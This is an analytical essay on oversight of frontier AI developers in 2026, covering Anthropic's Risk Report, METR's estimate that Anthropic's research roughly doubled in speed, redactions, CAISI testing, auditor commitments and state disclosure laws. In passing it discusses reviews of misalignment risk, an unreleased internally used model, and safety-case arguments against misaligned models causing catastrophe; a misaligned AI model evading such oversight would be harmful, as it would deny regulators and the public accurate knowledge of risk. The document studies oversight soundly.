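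Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, describing the situation on 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There the company gave a central estimate slightly under 2 and expected the true figure to be lower if anything, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

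Both versions can be true, but the public one would lead readers to think Anthropic knew whether it had crossed the line, when the private one shows that it didn't know.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had less confidence in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also revealed Model 2, a more capable model that it used heavily for its own work and had no plans to release. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's combined benchmark index, about a month of progress, which on its own would suggest a minor update. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

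METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

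Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The wording mattered because Anthropic had tied a policy to the number. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing came almost four months after the date the August report describes.

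### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent just over eleven weeks on the work, or about half a person-year. METR held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access to them.

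Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their evidence included the benchmark index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

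Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Whether the company had crossed its threshold could depend on this guess. If the pace had doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The company would then have met a threshold that counts all progress, but might not have met one that counts only AI's contribution. Informal staff polls did little to settle the question. Employees said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait weeks for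 a training run.

AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary is fair but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, meaning those whose results a computer or an expert can easily grade. It is much less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some items were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

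Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if a company has found a faster way to do AI research, publishing the details could speed up what the assessment was meant to warn about. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

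Commercial confidentiality is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator. Bank examiners routinely read trade secrets and have a legal duty to keep them confidential. A US regulator with a similar right of access and a similar duty could have read METR's full text without helping the developer's competitors.

The August report also had redactions. Anthropic had Claude review part of the report and published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude objected to the complete removal of one incident, which it ranked among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude wrote that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair, but outsiders can't judge them because the incident is missing from the report.

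A regulator that followed the subject only through public documents would have known roughly this much:

| Question | After 14 August | After 5 November | Still hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic's progress? | AI is speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | About twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, with 1.3 or 3 also possible | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
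| Had it crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July? | No | Plausibly | Much of the internal data behind the two answers |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | A significant but unsettled share | Perhaps 80% by October, a subjective guess | Some of the evidence for and against other causes |
| Could the July models cause a catastrophe? | The risk is low | METR agrees for automated research | At least one incident relevant to alignment |

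Suppose a medical-device agency reviews its rules for AI products once a year. In that year, a developer at Anthropic's new pace would make as much progress as it would have made in 16 months to three years at the old pace. The agency would probably want different review schedules for the two ends of that range, but it can't see the evidence that might narrow it.

### Who chose METR, and on what terms

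Anthropic itself chose METR to review its risk report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, can request an outside review of the report, but according to thezvi, the Trust had not done so.

Factories in Gujarat had influence over their auditors because they both chose and paid them. Anthropic chose METR but did not pay it, so it had only the first kind of influence. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though it accepts free tokens from developers. It used the tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis.

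The terms improved during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact or veto their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows a client can suppress the whole document may soften it, and readers could not detect that.

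Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a better arrangement on 15 October, under which a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The November terms gave METR sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called the comparison misleading and concluded that METR was not a meaningful check. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and was too close to the company. An accountant might have to decline an audit because of ties like those METR itself discloses: some of its staff have "strong social ties"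 to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

The November documents are some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, since METR said publicly that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it had denied crossing. But METR still had no authority over Anthropic. It could publish its disagreement but not make the company correct the August report, slow its research or grant access again next year. Banks, by contrast, are legally required to give their supervisors access.

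In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR had described a more demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust them on difficult scientific judgements. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell the competent ones from the friendly ones. Cotra accepted that redactions would make this impossible to achieve fully. METR's assessment six weeks later fell well short of that standard, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

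### CAISI and the tests before release

CAISI, the federal government's own tester, is part of the Commerce Department and replaced the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. Its stated task, quoted in The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), is to "conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research" on frontier models. The Commerce Department has told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tests Chinese models.

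Developers take part voluntarily. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and the Trump administration renegotiated Biden-era agreements. In August the White House discussed a further framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) that under this framework a company may submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for which models qualify is classified.

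The White House did not publish the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller developers had complained, suspecting that the government was giving the companies included in the discussions a head start. Sector regulators also have reason to object, because a bank supervisor who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether the government has examined a given model, and may take silence about it as reassurance.

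CAISI's results go mainly to the security side of government. In 2024 its predecessor set up a task force to test models for national security risks, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The founding members included neither a bank supervisor nor the FDA. CAISI can share findings with either, but it can also promise developers to keep their submissions secret. The Fed waited months for Mythos, which suggests that being part of the same government did not help it much.

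Tests before release also miss models that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a test triggered by release would never have happened. But the model was writing code and generating data inside the company, where it could influence every later model.

### An auditor by 31 December

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

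The dates and the companies are therefore settled, but much of what would make the audits useful is still undecided. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That could mean a team like METR's with months of internal access, or an accounting firm that checks whether the company followed its own procedures. Companies also have to pick their auditors a month before the standards are due. A standard for internal controls specifies what a company should have in place, but it doesn't by itself determine who may be the auditor, whether the auditor can examine an unreleased model, or whether the report goes to the company's board, the White House or a regulator. Each company will use its own contract to settle whatever the standards leave out.

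Anthropic has published a test of independence for its evaluators, which says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it named SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture passes the test on a natural reading, because it would survive losing Anthropic. But it also sells its clients services built on Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation that METR doesn't share. Accounting regulators wrote detailed rules, mostly after scandals, to settle similar questions about which interests should disqualify an auditor.

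A reporting requirement would help sector regulators more than a perfect definition of auditor independence. If auditors had to send CAISI a copy of any serious finding, with the model version and test conditions, at least one public body would have the findings from all six companies. Without such a rule, a bank supervisor would learn only what a company or its auditor decided to publish.

### Reports to California and New York

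California already requires some disclosure under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that covers their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators in it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries could cover a model like Model 2, which would never reach CAISI through a release.

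New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. This could be the shortest route in the country from an AI developer to a sector regulator, although the law does not require the new office's staff and the bank examiners to talk to each other.

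California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government or to other state agencies, but it doesn't have to, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. This legal requirement is close to what METR negotiated with Anthropic. Developers must also keep the unredacted original for five years, so it is available if the attorney general asks for it.

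Neither law clearly covers the finding in METR's assessment. If a developer's research doubles in speed, no incident has occurred and nobody has been hurt. The developer might mention the change in a quarterly summary of internal risks, but it would decide how much to write about it.

### Who should do the reviewing

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets, in which private reviewers would become licensed regulators. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator to achieve them. These regulators would compete on methods and price, and could pay salaries that agencies can't match. METR would gain a great deal from such a licence, because developers could no longer choose to go without a reviewer.

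A developer could still replace METR with a more accommodating reviewer, as issuers could with rating agencies. The new reviewer would not have to be dishonest, because defensible assumptions give figures anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. One firm could report that a client was comfortably below a threshold of two, and another that it was far above. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would judge the private regulators by their results and withdraw the licences of those that let standards slip. But as with banks' risk models, results are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, so a lenient regulator's clients could look as safe as a strict one's for years.

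Others want government to review safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, aviation and offshore oil industries have long used them. The developer would have to persuade officials before going ahead. Anthropic's August report already closely resembles a safety case, since its chapter on misalignment bases its conclusion on eight numbered claims.

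The main objection is that people who write a safety case already believe the system is safe. After a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's report, which lists eight ways that misaligned models might cause a catastrophe and argues against each. Ruling out the dangers a company has thought of is weak evidence about the rest. Cotra adds that the science is too immature for this kind of checking. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are so general that nobody could cleanly verify or disprove them, and outsiders would do better to look for their own evidence.

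Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument lets critics find missing steps, and METR's earlier work supports them. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Anthropic was free to ignore the criticism, whereas a company that needed an official's approval would have had to fix the argument first.

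A third proposal is continuous supervision, with officials stationed at the developer as they are at nuclear plants and the largest banks. These officials would not need to wait for a release, an incident or a quarterly summary. METR treated the date when most employees got access to a model as one of the most useful in its assessment, and a resident supervisor would learn of that access the same day.

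Critics doubt that the government could hire qualified people. Anyone able to judge a training run can earn far more at the company being supervised, and the few who accept the job may come to share the company's views. Placing staff at a company also doesn't guarantee that they will catch problems. The OCC had examiners at JPMorgan and the NRC had inspectors at Davis-Besse, and both missed warnings they already had. The best reply is that officials can get outside expertise more easily than private experts can acquire legal powers. METR already partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so it could presumably do the same for American supervisors. In August, a supervisor with a right of access could have read Anthropic's private report alongside the public one and asked that week about the factor-of-two difference between them, instead of learning of it from METR twelve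 weeks later.
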